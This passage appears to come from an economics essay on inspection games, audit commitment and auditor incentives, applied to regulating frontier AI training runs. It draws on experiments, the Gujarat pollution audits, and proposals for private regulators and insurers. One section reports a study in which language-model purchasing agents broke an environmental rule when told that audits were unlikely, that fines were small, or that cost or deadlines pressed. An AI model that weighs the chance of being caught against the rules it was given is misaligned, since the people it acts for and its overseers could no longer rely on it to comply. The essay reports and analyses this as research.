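Rauhut (2009) tested the same prediction in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) wrote that the earlier experiment confirmed that higher penalties reduce inspections and do not affect crime. Rauhut and Junker's data support only the claim about inspections.

The 2015 experiment, with 200 subjects, tested the effect of changing the inspectors' incentives rather than the thieves' penalty. The theory predicts that stronger incentives to inspect will reduce crime without increasing inspections. Crime fell, but inspections also rose. Rauhut distinguishes a "strategic" effect, in which one side's incentives change the other side's behaviour, from an "own" effect, in which a side's incentives change its own behaviour. The theory predicts only the strategic effect, but the subjects showed both.

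This is mildly good news for a regulator. In the oracle game, once the probability of detection reaches 25%, cheaper information lowers the violation rate but doesn't change that probability. If real inspectors also inspect more when inspections are cheaper, detection will rise above 25%, and a developer that notices will have no reason to violate. These experiments did not test the oracle game, though, because inspectors could only choose whether to inspect, and could not pay for a slightly better chance of an answer.

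Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, compared fines for people who break a standard with bonuses for people who meet it. In their version of the game, the standard analysis predicts that fines deter violations and bonuses encourage them. The prediction about bonuses follows if the inspecting authority pays the bonus whenever it checks someone who has complied, because inspections then cost it more. In the inspection game with a cost of 8 per inspection and a saving of 80 for each violation found, suppose the regulator also pays 10 each time it inspects an honest developer. Inspecting is then worthwhile only when violations reach 20%, double the rate without bonuses.

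Fines deterred violations in the experiment. This does not help to decide between Tsebelis and the critics, because the theory predicts deterrence whenever the inspector collects the fine, as the inspector did here. The Leipzig result is more informative because the theory predicted no effect there, but one appeared.

### Paying for answers that change nothing

In both the inspection game and the oracle game, the regulator is assumed to stop paying for information once it is sure of the answer, which is why some violations always remain. But people sometimes pay for information they cannot use.

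In *Paying for confidence*, Eliaz and Schotter (2010) hid a $20 prize in one of two boxes. Box A held the prize with certainty in one state of the world and with 60% probability in the other, so it was the better choice in both. Before choosing, subjects could pay 50 cents to learn the state, though knowing it gave them no reason to change boxes. Of 23 subjects, 18 paid.

In another version, the researchers first asked subjects which box they would choose in each state, to show them that knowing the state would not change their choice. Even then, 11 of 21 paid. When the offer came after the choice, only one of 21 did. Eliaz and Schotter conclude that people want to feel confident when they decide. Most of those who paid cared more about ruling out the worst case than confirming the best one, and subjects kept paying even after practice.

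An official with the same preference might keep auditing developers that have almost certainly complied, even though this is wasteful. If developers expected these audits, and the chance of detection stayed above the deterrence threshold, they would have no reason to violate the rules, just as if the official had committed to auditing them.

Counting on that would be rash. The fee in the experiment was a fortieth of the prize, and nobody was trying to outwit the subjects. The inspectors in Leipzig inspected too rarely when the penalty was low, so they had no general craving for information. And if the craving disappears once people have made up their minds, an official who has already allowed a training run may see little point in checking it later.

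### More visits to factories

Field evidence is harder to interpret than laboratory evidence because regulators see only the violations they catch, while experimenters record every theft. If developers violate in 10% of runs and the regulator detects a quarter of the violations, it catches a violation in 2.5% of runs. If it doubles the chance of detection to 50% and developers respond by halving their violations to 5% of runs, it still catches 2.5%. Anyone relying on its records could wrongly conclude that the extra audits had no effect.

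A good field study therefore measures conduct separately from the number of violations inspectors find. It also assigns inspections partly at random, because inspectors otherwise go where they expect trouble, and frequent inspections would then be associated with high pollution even if every visit reduced it.

For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate at one group of factories. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance with the emission standards rose only slightly.

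Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra inspections had little effect because of how the experiment allocated them. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator had chosen. To separate the effect of more visits from the effect of choosing which plants to visit, they modeled a regulator that sees a rough signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce it most. They estimate that half of the plants receive less than one visit a year, while the plants that look dirtiest may receive ten. Visits the regulator chooses cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

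The weak effect of the extra visits is an experimental result, but the threefold difference comes from simulations, so it depends on how the model assumes the regulator makes its choices. That assumption may be too generous to the regulator, since the model has it trying to cut pollution as much as it can. The study also found that the real regulator had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

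A made-up example shows how much targeting could matter for training runs. Suppose there are 20 runs and the regulator can afford five inspections, each certain to find any violation. An undetected violation would gain the developer 20 million dollars in 12 of the runs and 300 million in the other eight. Any detected violation would cost the developer a net 300 million. Deterring violations then requires a chance of inspection above 6.25% for the 12 runs and above 50% for the eight.

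If the regulator spreads its inspections evenly, each run faces a 25% chance of detection. That is four times the chance needed to deter violations in the 12 runs but half the chance needed in the other eight, so developers violate in all eight. If the regulator inspects the eight runs with probability 52.5% and the 12 with probability 6.7%, it deters every violation with the same five inspections and the same average audit rate of 25%. This assumes that it keeps to these rates even though it will find no violations.

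The regulator has to know on which runs developers are tempted to break the rules. With only a handful of developers, it can inspect every company, so the hard part is choosing which runs to examine and how deeply.

American air-pollution inspections are a much larger operation. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, estimate about 20,000 visits a year between 1985 and 2001, at an average cost of $2,000 to $5,000 each. Even at $2,000 a visit, the programme cost about $40 million a year. They caution that pollutants may end up in waste water and solids instead of the air, and that if the plant treats this waste badly, the pollution has only moved. A developer could likewise move risky work from a training run that inspectors will examine to one they won't. Fewer violations in the inspected runs would then overstate the benefit of inspection.

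Hanna and Oliva note that monitoring without any financial consequence may or may not reduce emissions. They cite work on education by Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, which found that when programmes combined monitoring with incentives, much of the effect came from the incentives. In the inspection game, monitoring without a financial consequence means that f is close to zero. The deterrence threshold is then close to 100%, and hardly any increase in audits could reach it.

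### AI agents that read about an audit

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave 12 language models the role of Penny, a purchasing assistant in a simulated company's chat system. An employee asked for toner cartridges. Penny's instructions mentioned a state environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000, and sometimes the likelihood of an audit and the size of the fine. The cheapest supplier without an environmental certificate charged $2,800 and the cheapest with one charged $5,200, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

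The models received only phrases such as "unlikely but possible", to which the researchers assigned rough probabilities for their analysis. The last column below gives the deterrence threshold for a company that keeps the $2,400 even if it is fined.

| Likelihood of an audit, as worded | Fine | Assumed probability | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unlikely but possible" | $2,400 | 20% | 100% |
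| "possible" | $4,800 | 50% | 50% |
| "likely" | $7,200 | 80% | 33% |

With the smallest fine, then, even a certain audit would only have cancelled the saving.

When the instructions stated the rule as a command and left out penalties, 10 of the 12 models chose a certified supplier every time. Adding the unlikely audit and the small fine to these instructions cut compliance from 100% to 34% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for its Gemma 4. Gemini's compliance returned to 100% when the audit was likely and the fine was large. When the instructions only stated that the regulation existed, the small fine reduced compliance in half the models, in one case from 93% to 40%.

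Okamoto and colleagues compare this to the economists Gneezy and Rustichini's finding that parents collected their children late from day-care centres more often after the centres introduced a fine. Lateness had been prohibited, and the fine made it something parents could pay for. The introduction to the AI study overstates the parallel by describing a substantial drop in compliance across all the models, when five of the 12 stayed at 100% under the commanded rule with the small fine.

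Ordinary deterrence theory might explain why a small fine would reduce compliance, although they argue that it cannot. A model that reads about a legal requirement and no penalty may assume that the usual penalties apply. If it is then told that audits are unlikely and the fine is $2,400, enforcement is weaker than it had assumed, and a simple calculation favours the cheaper supplier. An instruction stating that there was no penalty would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

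The experiment cannot separate the effect of more likely audits from that of larger fines, because the two always rose together. Each combination of model and instructions had 25 trials, so each compliance rate is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way. The rates are also upper bounds, because they exclude trials in which the model named no supplier.

Some models complied much more often after hearing that a peer company had been fined. With the small fine, this news raised compliance from 8% to 92% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini. News that a peer had escaped an audit had a smaller effect, statistically significant in only two models. If companies react at all similarly, a regulator might deter more violations by publicising one case than by carrying out several inspections without publicity.

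Pressure from inside the company could override these effects. A board policy that put cost first reduced compliance to 4% or less in five models, whatever the fine. An urgent deadline, combined with the small fine and the neutrally worded rule, reduced compliance to 9% or less in every model.

In Agarwal and colleagues' solver-auditor experiments, one model's decisions to check affected how another model learned, so the auditing had real consequences. With adaptive rewards, the share of wrong programs fell from 62% to 29%, which is the cut in hallucinations described earlier. With fixed rewards, it stayed near 60%. The researchers used a small model and trained each version only once, so luck may account for part of the gap.

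On a separate set of 400 programming tasks, the model with adaptive rewards gave wrong answers to 57%, compared with 84% for a model with simple fixed rewards. But it declined to answer much more often and solved fewer tasks. If stricter audits led developers to cancel runs, a regulator could similarly see fewer violations but also fewer useful models. The experiment changed both players' rewards and never set an audit rate directly, so it cannot show the effect of more audits alone.

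Such experiments bear most directly on companies that hand regulated decisions to AI agents. If an agent decides which safety checks a training run needs, what it has read about audits, budgets and deadlines may determine whether the run complies. The experiments are poor evidence about how the company itself would behave. Penny pays no fine and has no memory of the last inspection. The models were also trained on much human writing about fines, so a response that fits deterrence theory may only reproduce that writing. In three of the models, compliance fell by 40 to 68 points when the rule was phrased as a statement instead of a command. A company whose lawyers read the statute would hardly be so sensitive to its phrasing.

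### Below the threshold

Given the inspection game's payoffs, compliance should go from none to full once the chance of detection passes 25%, so raising that chance from 10% to 20% should have no effect.

*An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis* (Hörisch and Strassmair, 2008) provides the most direct test. In the experiment, 258 students played a game in which one player, who had 50 points, could take up to 90 from a passive second player. With a set probability, the theft failed and the thief paid a fixed fine. No inspector chose how hard to look, so strategic reactions could not confound the result.

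In the notation of the inspection game, g is 90 for someone who takes everything, and f is the fine. For a person who cares only about average earnings, these values give a threshold for each version of the game.

| Chance of detection | Fine | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | none |
| 50% | 25 | 78% |
| 60% | 6 | 94% |
| 60% | 20 | 82% |
| 70% | 40 | 69% |
| 80% | 40 | 69% |

Only very strong incentives, like those in the bottom row, deterred people from taking, which fits the idea of a threshold. But the response below the threshold was not flat. People took significantly more with a 60% chance of detection and a fine of 20 than with no penalty at all.

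Hörisch and Strassmair explain this by dividing their subjects into two types. Selfish people responded to incentives as Becker predicted. Fair-minded people took more as the incentives grew, until the incentives became very strong. The threat of a fine seems to have displaced their own reasons for restraint. This effect lasted, since many of them took more in a given version of the experiment if they had been through a stricter version first. Incentives still backfired when the researchers called the act "stealing" and the fine a "penalty".

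A weak audit scheme could therefore lead to less compliance than no scheme at all among people who had been following the rule out of conviction. It is hard to tell how much of this effect is due to detection alone, because the design mostly changed the fine and the chance of detection together. Only the last two rows show the chance of detection rising while a positive fine stays constant.

The factories in Gujarat showed no such backfire, and their slight improvement is compatible with thresholds that differ between firms. For example, three developers might gain 50, 100 and 300 from an undetected violation and each lose 300 if the regulator caught them. Their thresholds would be 14%, 25% and 50%, so raising the chance of detection from 10% to 20% would deter only the developer with the least to gain. Across hundreds of factories with different thresholds, compliance would rise gradually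 as detection became more likely.

The frontier AI industry has too few developers for their individual responses to average out into a gradual change, so a modest increase in audits might completely change one developer's conduct or have no effect on anyone's. A regulator also couldn't learn much from its own statistics. If developers carried out 20 runs a year and the regulator detected a quarter of violations, it would catch an average of one violation every two years under a policy with a 10% violation rate, and one every four years under a policy with a 5% rate. It would need nearly fifty years under each policy to clearly distinguish the difference from chance.

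Developers also face larger stakes than Hörisch and Strassmair's students, who earned about 12 euros each. A developer with hundreds of millions at risk can pay lawyers to work out whether a violation is worthwhile, which may make it behave more like the selfish type. Multiplying both the gain g and the loss f by a thousand leaves the threshold, g/(g + f), unchanged. But if the gain grows from 100 to 1,000 while the law holds the loss at 300, the threshold rises from 25% to 77%.

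Finally, the laboratory subjects were placed in new pairs or groups each time, whereas a regulator and a developer will deal with each other for years. The developer can learn how often inspections happen, whatever the official policy, and the regulator can respond to a violation by scrutinizing later runs more closely. If that scrutiny would cost the developer another 100, the loss from detection rises from 300 to 400 and the threshold falls from 25% to 20%.

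## Keeping the promise to inspect: commitment and auditors' incentives

In the games discussed so far, some violations always remain, because a regulator that was sure of compliance would stop paying for audits. The prediction changes if the regulator can commit, meaning it sets its audit policy in advance and follows it even when an audit no longer seems worth the cost.

The oracle game shows how much commitment is worth. As before, the regulator pays x for a chance of I(x) = √(kx) of learning what the developer did, and violating is no longer profitable once that chance exceeds 25%. The table compares regulators with and without commitment when information is expensive (k = 0.01) and when it is cheaper (k = 0.0625). Amounts are in millions of dollars per run.

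| | k = 0.01, no commitment | k = 0.01, commitment | k = 0.0625, no commitment | k = 0.0625, commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 8% | just over 25% | 25% | just over 25% |
| Payment | 0.64 | 6.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Runs with action on suspicion | 18.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violation rate | 20% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Regulator's total loss | 19.36 | 6.25 | 9 | 1 |

At k = 0.01, the committed regulator spends ten times as much on audits as the uncommitted one, but its total loss is two thirds lower. At k = 0.0625, the two spend practically the same amount and have practically the same chance of detecting a violation, but only the uncommitted regulator faces violations. It cannot raise that chance even slightly above 25%, because developers would then comply and it would stop paying for audits.

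Committing to a 25% chance of detection is not worthwhile when k is below about 0.0032, because it costs more than the violations it would prevent. At k = 0.01, a regulator could reduce its loss to about 4.3 by buying less information and also promising to halt some runs without evidence. But it would then be halting runs it knew to be compliant, which a court is unlikely to allow.

Keeping the promise is the harder problem, because at k = 0.01 the regulator saves 6.25 million each time it quietly skips an audit. If developers notice and stop believing it, every later run costs it 19.36 million instead of 6.25 million, or about 13 million more. A regulator that expects to oversee even one more run should therefore keep its word if developers would notice immediately. If they take three runs to notice, the regulator saves almost 19 million first, which may appeal to an official who expects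 to have left by then. A legislature can reduce the temptation by giving the regulator money that it can spend only on audits.

### Auditing with and without commitment

*Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) studies the same problem in contracts. In its model, a buyer hires a producer whose costs the buyer cannot see. The producer may overstate its costs to charge more, and the buyer can pay for an audit. If the buyer cannot commit to auditing, the contract has to give the producer a reason to be honest and the buyer a reason to audit.

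These two aims conflict, since nobody would pay to audit a producer that was certain to be honest. In an earlier version of the model, from Khalil (1991), *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts*, the buyer decides after production whether to audit. The buyer audits at random, and no contract can guarantee honest claims. The buyer also orders more from a producer that reports high costs than it would if it knew the costs were high.

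Khalil found that a buyer who cannot commit to an audit policy audits more often than one who can. In the oracle game, the committed regulator audits more when information is expensive and about equally often when it is cheap. The size of the order probably explains the difference. A larger order at a high price makes a false claim more lucrative, so more frequent audits are needed to discourage it, whereas the gain from a violation in the oracle game is fixed. A high audit rate therefore doesn't prove that a regulator has committed itself.

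A government might make its promise to audit believable by delegating the audits. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, consider a government that can commit to publicly checkable totals for its tax audits but not to how it divides the audit budget among taxpayers. If it runs the audits itself, it does worse than it would under full commitment. If it delegates them to a manager paid by a simple formula based on the same totals, it does as well as under full commitment. This pay gives the manager a reason to carry out audits that the government would prefer to skip.

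The public might be able to check how many audits of training runs an agency completed and what it spent, but not how closely its staff read the logs. Delegation would help only if the government left the manager's pay and budget alone after violations fell, and it commits the government to little if a minister can rewrite the formula the next year.

Another approach is to limit what the regulator learns before it decides whether to audit. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) adds a mediator to the contract problem. The party with private information reports to the mediator, who picks a contract partly at random. The party that can audit sees the contract but not the report, so it stays uncertain enough for an audit to be worth paying for, even if it hasn't promised to audit at a certain rate.

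### Announcing the rate but not the dates

A committed regulator has to tell developers its audit rate, because a rate they don't know about cannot influence them. But it has to keep secret which runs it will audit. Suppose there are 20 runs a year and the regulator has the budget for six audits, each certain to find a violation. If it picks the six at random, a violation in any run has a 30% chance of being detected, and no violation is profitable. If it names the six runs in advance, its average audit rate is still 30%, but developers can break the rules in the other 14 without being caught.

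Another field experiment in Gujarat used both scheduled and unannounced visits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) notes that environmental auditors there arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution controls only on the day of the measurement. In the experiment, independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings. This rate was public, but the engineers arrived unannounced.

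Random audits make it harder to tell whether a regulator is keeping its promise. A regulator that audits each of 20 runs a year with a probability of 30% will audit three or fewer in about one year out of nine. Promising exactly six audits is easier to check, but developers who have counted six visits by September know they won't be audited again that year. The regulator could avoid this by drawing the six runs in a public lottery at the end of the year, but it would then find violations too late to prevent much of the harm.

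### When no inspector comes

Developers may also doubt that the regulator can audit them. In Lukyanov (2026), *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, a firm does not know which of two types of inspector it faces. A functioning inspector chooses between low and high effort, and high effort makes an audit more likely. A constrained inspector audits at a fixed low rate, for example because it lacks access to information. The inspector, in turn, does not know whether the firm always complies or violates when it benefits from doing so. Both sides see whether an audit occurs in each period. An audit can miss a violation, but if it finds one, the relationship ends.

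Lukyanov assumes that a constrained inspector audits less often than a functioning inspector, even one that makes little effort. Each period without an audit therefore makes the firm more confident that its inspector is constrained.

Some invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. A developer initially believes there is a 20% chance that the regulator is constrained. A constrained regulator audits 10% of runs, and a functioning one that tries hard audits 40%. If a run contains a violation, an audit finds it 90% of the time. The chance of detection is therefore 0.9 × (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40%) = 30.6%, which is enough to deter violations.

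By Bayes' rule, each run without an audit multiplies the odds that the regulator is constrained by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. After three such runs, the developer thinks there is a 46% chance that the regulator is constrained and a 23.6% chance of detection, which is low enough that it now gains by violating. This can easily happen to a good regulator, since one that audits 40% of runs will leave three in a row unaudited 22% of the time.

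Lukyanov calls the result a capacity trap. The firm violates, and a functioning inspector cannot restore deterrence by trying harder because it is already at maximum effort. Under certain conditions on payoffs and beliefs, a long enough stretch without audits leads to this outcome in every equilibrium, however much the players care about the future, as long as they discount it at all.

The calculation above treats each run separately, whereas the firm in Lukyanov's model looks ahead and knows that getting caught would cost it all its future profits. For patient firms, the stretch that guarantees a trap can be very long, and the theorem does not give the probability of such a stretch. The model also assumes that one finding ends the relationship, but a frontier developer would more likely pay a fine and carry on.

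An audit that finds nothing can release the regulator from the trap. In the example, an audit cuts by a factor of four the odds that the regulator is constrained, so one clean audit after three silent runs lowers the developer's suspicion from 46% to 17%, below its starting level. But a clean audit also makes the regulator more confident that the developer is honest, which could give it less reason to audit again.

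Lukyanov also compares inspectors that have the same average audit rate at the start but different minimum rates. Suppose the constrained regulator can manage 20% instead of 10%, and the functioning one only 37.5% instead of 40%. The initial chance of detection is still 30.6%, but it now takes seven runs without an audit, instead of three, to bring it below 25%. Lukyanov likewise finds that a higher minimum keeps expected auditing higher after a period without audits, though the comparison does not establish when firms would begin to violate. For a new agency, this is a reason to secure basic staff and access before investing in its most ambitious audits.

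The firm in this model knows about its own audits because it hosts them. Other developers do not see those audits, so if the regulator publishes only penalties, they cannot tell a year of clean audits from a year of no audits. They could if the regulator also published the clean audits.

### Paying auditors who find nothing

A government that delegates audits has to decide what to pay auditors for. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both Eyes Open* that paying them a bounty for each violation they catch would undermine a market of private auditors for AI companies. Such bounties are still attractive because the government pays nothing when there is nothing to report.

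In their model, companies race to develop a new AI capability. In the main example, a company that skips safety precautions moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one but runs a 60% risk of disaster. An auditor can either invest in high-quality methods, which catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, or offer a low-quality audit that never catches anyone. A company that gets caught has to slow down to half the speed of a safe one. The auditor takes a net loss of 1 on a high-quality audit before any government payment, and breaks even on a low-quality one.

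The auditor moves first, and the companies see its choice. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when their auditor is good. The government cannot directly see how good an auditor is. It has a budget of 1.2 for each company audited. Under a bounty, the government pays an auditor that catches an unsafe company. Under what Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, it always pays the auditor, but takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. The table gives the auditor's profit.

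| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because its companies respond to audit quality. A good auditor deters them, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty, and loses the extra 1 that quality costs, whether the bounty is 1.2 or 1,000. Auditors therefore choose low quality, and the companies are unsafe. With vigilant incentives, a good auditor keeps its payment when companies behave well, while a bad one loses it. A payment slightly above 1 is then enough to make good auditing worthwhile.

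Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. Bounties had almost no effect on safety. Vigilant incentives led many auditors to invest in quality, but not all, because when companies are safe regardless of who audits them, a low-quality auditor earns 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2 (first row of the table). Auditors then grow complacent, and unsafe behaviour can return. In the published version, Bova and colleagues (2024) add that the benefits of the incentives are weaker in a market of about ten AI companies, which is closer to the situation at the frontier.

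The model also includes a form of commitment, because companies see whether an auditor has invested in quality before they decide how safe to be. In the oracle game, the developer never sees the payment. When bounties have some effect in the inspection game, as when the inspector keeps the fines, this is because neither side sees the other's choice and because a few violations always remain, whose fines pay for the inspections.

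Vigilant incentives depend on the government finding out what the auditor missed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that this requires independent monitoring, but in their calculations the government always finds out. If it discovered only a fifth of missed violations, a bad auditor would keep its payment four times in five, and the payment would have to exceed 5, rather than 1, for high quality to be the better choice. A fifth may be optimistic, because many violations in a training run would cause no visible incident.

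### Who hires the auditor

The best evidence on what happens when auditors have reasons to be accurate comes from Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm that they hire and pay themselves. The rules for auditors looked strict, since they had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licences for false reports.

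Before the experiment, auditors and factories told Duflo and colleagues that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, about $200 to $300. Factories under the existing system reported paying 24,000 rupees on average. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

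The experiment covered 473 factories and lasted two years. For about half of them, the researchers changed the system in several ways at once:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund and nothing from the factory.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

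Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a pollution reading met the legal standard, often placing it just below the limit. These false reports were 80% less common under the new system. The improvement was not simply due to better auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one.

The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Simply doubling the number of inspections in Gujarat, as the previous section described, had much less effect on compliance.

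Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and could not measure their separate effects. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody checked the readings, a factory could pay an auditor on the side, and if factories chose their auditors, those who hoped to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the results, because they estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

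The second-year pay scheme resembles a vigilant incentive. Auditors earned their fee whether or not they found pollution, and lost part of it if an independent repeat visit contradicted them. These visits also provided the information that Bova and colleagues assume the government has. To do the same for training runs, a second team would have to re-examine a sample of audits, with enough access to find what the first team missed.

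Assigning auditors at random would be harder in frontier AI than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and where the factories were small or medium-sized. There are few frontier developers and few people who could audit them. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician interviewed in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), says an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team. Paying auditors centrally looks easier to copy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that a fund run by an independent non-profit, rather than the AI companies, choose and pay the assessors.

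Auditors can lose their independence without taking money. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies, with access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Chiodo told Krywko that such auditors would go to Friday staff drinks and find it hard to criticise people who had almost become their friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Amodei's plan would let Anthropic redact proprietary or security-sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

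The results from Gujarat are only partly reassuring on this point. They show that the same auditors can become more honest when their incentives change, but those auditors spent about three days a year at each factory, while an embedded evaluator would spend months with the same colleagues. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, though each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company trains its models.

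### Competing regulators or insurers

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues for going further and licensing private companies as regulators. She developed this idea, called a regulatory market, with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The government sets the outcomes it wants, for example that a model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Licensed private regulators turn those outcomes into technical requirements and compete for AI developers as customers. Each developer must hire one and stay in good standing with it.

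Hadfield's main argument is that AI companies hold most of the information about how their models work, and governments lack the staff and money to catch up. A market could attract private investment into better methods of testing and monitoring. The closest existing body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the supervision of a government agency. But it has a monopoly, whereas Hadfield wants several regulators to compete.

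Competition also worries Gabriel Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) points out that a developer can shop around for the most lenient verifier. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies issuing securities chose and paid the agencies. Some current bills would give AI developers a similar choice.

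Hadfield replies that private regulators can only be so lenient, because their market share "drops to zero" if the government takes away their licence. She would also have rules against conflicts of interest, and thinks competitors would report one another's failures. She expects capture to be no more likely than it is with public regulators, but does not expect to eliminate it. Weil answers that a government able to judge the verifiers' technical decisions would have much less need for verifiers.

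Hadfield reasonably responds that a government can judge results without knowing the best way to achieve them. That works for something like the accident rate of self-driving cars, but it works badly for rare disasters, where a lax regulator and a strict one may have identical records for years.

The threat of losing a licence may also be too small. In the payoffs used throughout, a developer that has committed a violation gains 100 million if the auditor keeps quiet and loses 300 million if the auditor reports it, so silence is worth 400 million to the developer. If an audit firm's licence is worth 50 million, even certain revocation would cost the firm far less than the developer could offer, whether as a bribe or, more plausibly, as years of future business. More generally, Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, found that when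 nobody can commit to auditing, an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise may be completely useless, even if sanctions on fraud are very stiff. They see this as a case for independent external auditors.

Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay the resulting claims, so it has a financial reason to assess developers accurately. It could hire the same experts as any other verifier and make coverage conditional on safety improvements. The government would set the minimum amount of coverage and check that insurers could pay claims. Weil cites Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing company, which began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who needed to understand the risks of electricity.

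Weil argues, against sceptics, that insurers can price such a new risk. They covered satellite launches before they had a history of losses to base prices on, and they can charge more where the evidence is thin. Charging more in those cases would reward developers for being easier to inspect. Policies would also keep up with the technology, since insurers would renew them every year and reassess the developer when it began a new frontier training run.

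Extreme risks are the most serious difficulty, as Weil acknowledges. Suppose a violation raises the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, and the insurer could pay at most 10 billion dollars. The expected harm is 1 billion dollars, but the insurer's expected loss is only 10 million, so it would never spend more than that to detect the violation. Weil therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, with public oversight of the risks that premiums do not cover. Another of Weil's suggestions is to make all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, which would likewise put the companies' own money at stake and have them review one another's incidents.

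Insurance handles the conflict of interest better than the commitment problem. Like a regulator, an insurer that believes a developer is complying saves money by skipping an inspection, and a developer that expects this can violate the rules. The insurer also cares only about violations that could lead to claims. If a developer fails to declare a training run that is unlikely to hurt anyone, the regulator may want to know, but the insurer has no reason to look.

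## Audits triggered by what the developer reports

Most regulators receive reports from the companies they oversee before they inspect them. Taxpayers file returns and factories submit emission readings, and the agency then decides which to check. Economists call this costly state verification. One party knows a fact and reports it, and the other can pay to check whether the report is true. The chance of an audit can then depend on the report. We assume here that an audit always reveals the truth.

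Suppose a law places extra duties on training runs above a certain size. The developer knows its run's size and declares it "below" or "above" the threshold. The payoffs are the same as before. A false "below" gains the developer $100 million if it goes undetected and loses it a net $300 million if an audit exposes it. An audit that exposes a false "below" prevents $80 million of the $100 million in harm, and each audit costs $8 million.

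No developer gains by falsely reporting "above", so the regulator only needs to audit "below" reports. If it ignored the reports, it would have to audit just over 25% of all runs to make lying unprofitable, at a cost of 2 million per run, averaged over all runs. If half of all runs are truly below the threshold, auditing just over 25% of the "below" reports instead lowers that average to 1 million.

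### From certain audits to random ones

In the classic model, from Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), a firm and an investor agree in advance when the firm will open its books and what it will pay. Only the firm sees its profits. When it keeps its books closed, its payment can't depend on profits, because it would always report whatever let it pay least. So it pays a fixed sum in good years, as with an ordinary loan, and in bad years it asks for verification and pays less, as in bankruptcy.

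A regulator that copied this scheme would audit every "below" report, since a developer that reports "below" is asking for leniency. If half of all runs are below, that would cost 4 million per run, four times as much as necessary. When a false report is certain to fail, the firm strictly prefers the truth, so the investor can lower the chance of an audit somewhat before lying becomes attractive. Townsend called this "a major criticism of the deterministic scheme" but could say little about the best random scheme.

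Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, worked out the optimal audit scheme for an authority that wants to extract money from someone whose wealth it cannot see. Payments rise with wealth, and the chance of an audit falls as reported wealth rises. Audits are generally random, and the scheme includes rebates after an audit. Random audits with rewards for honesty are also optimal, under very general conditions, when a government taxes people to redistribute income.

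Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, give a simple reason for the rebates. A refund after an audit goes only to people who told the truth, while a refund without an audit also goes to liars and so makes a false report more tempting. An efficient authority therefore raises refunds after audits as far as it can before it offers any without one. They also show that an efficient scheme in this setting can avoid random audits only if the authority takes everything up to a fixed sum and nothing beyond it, as a lender does.

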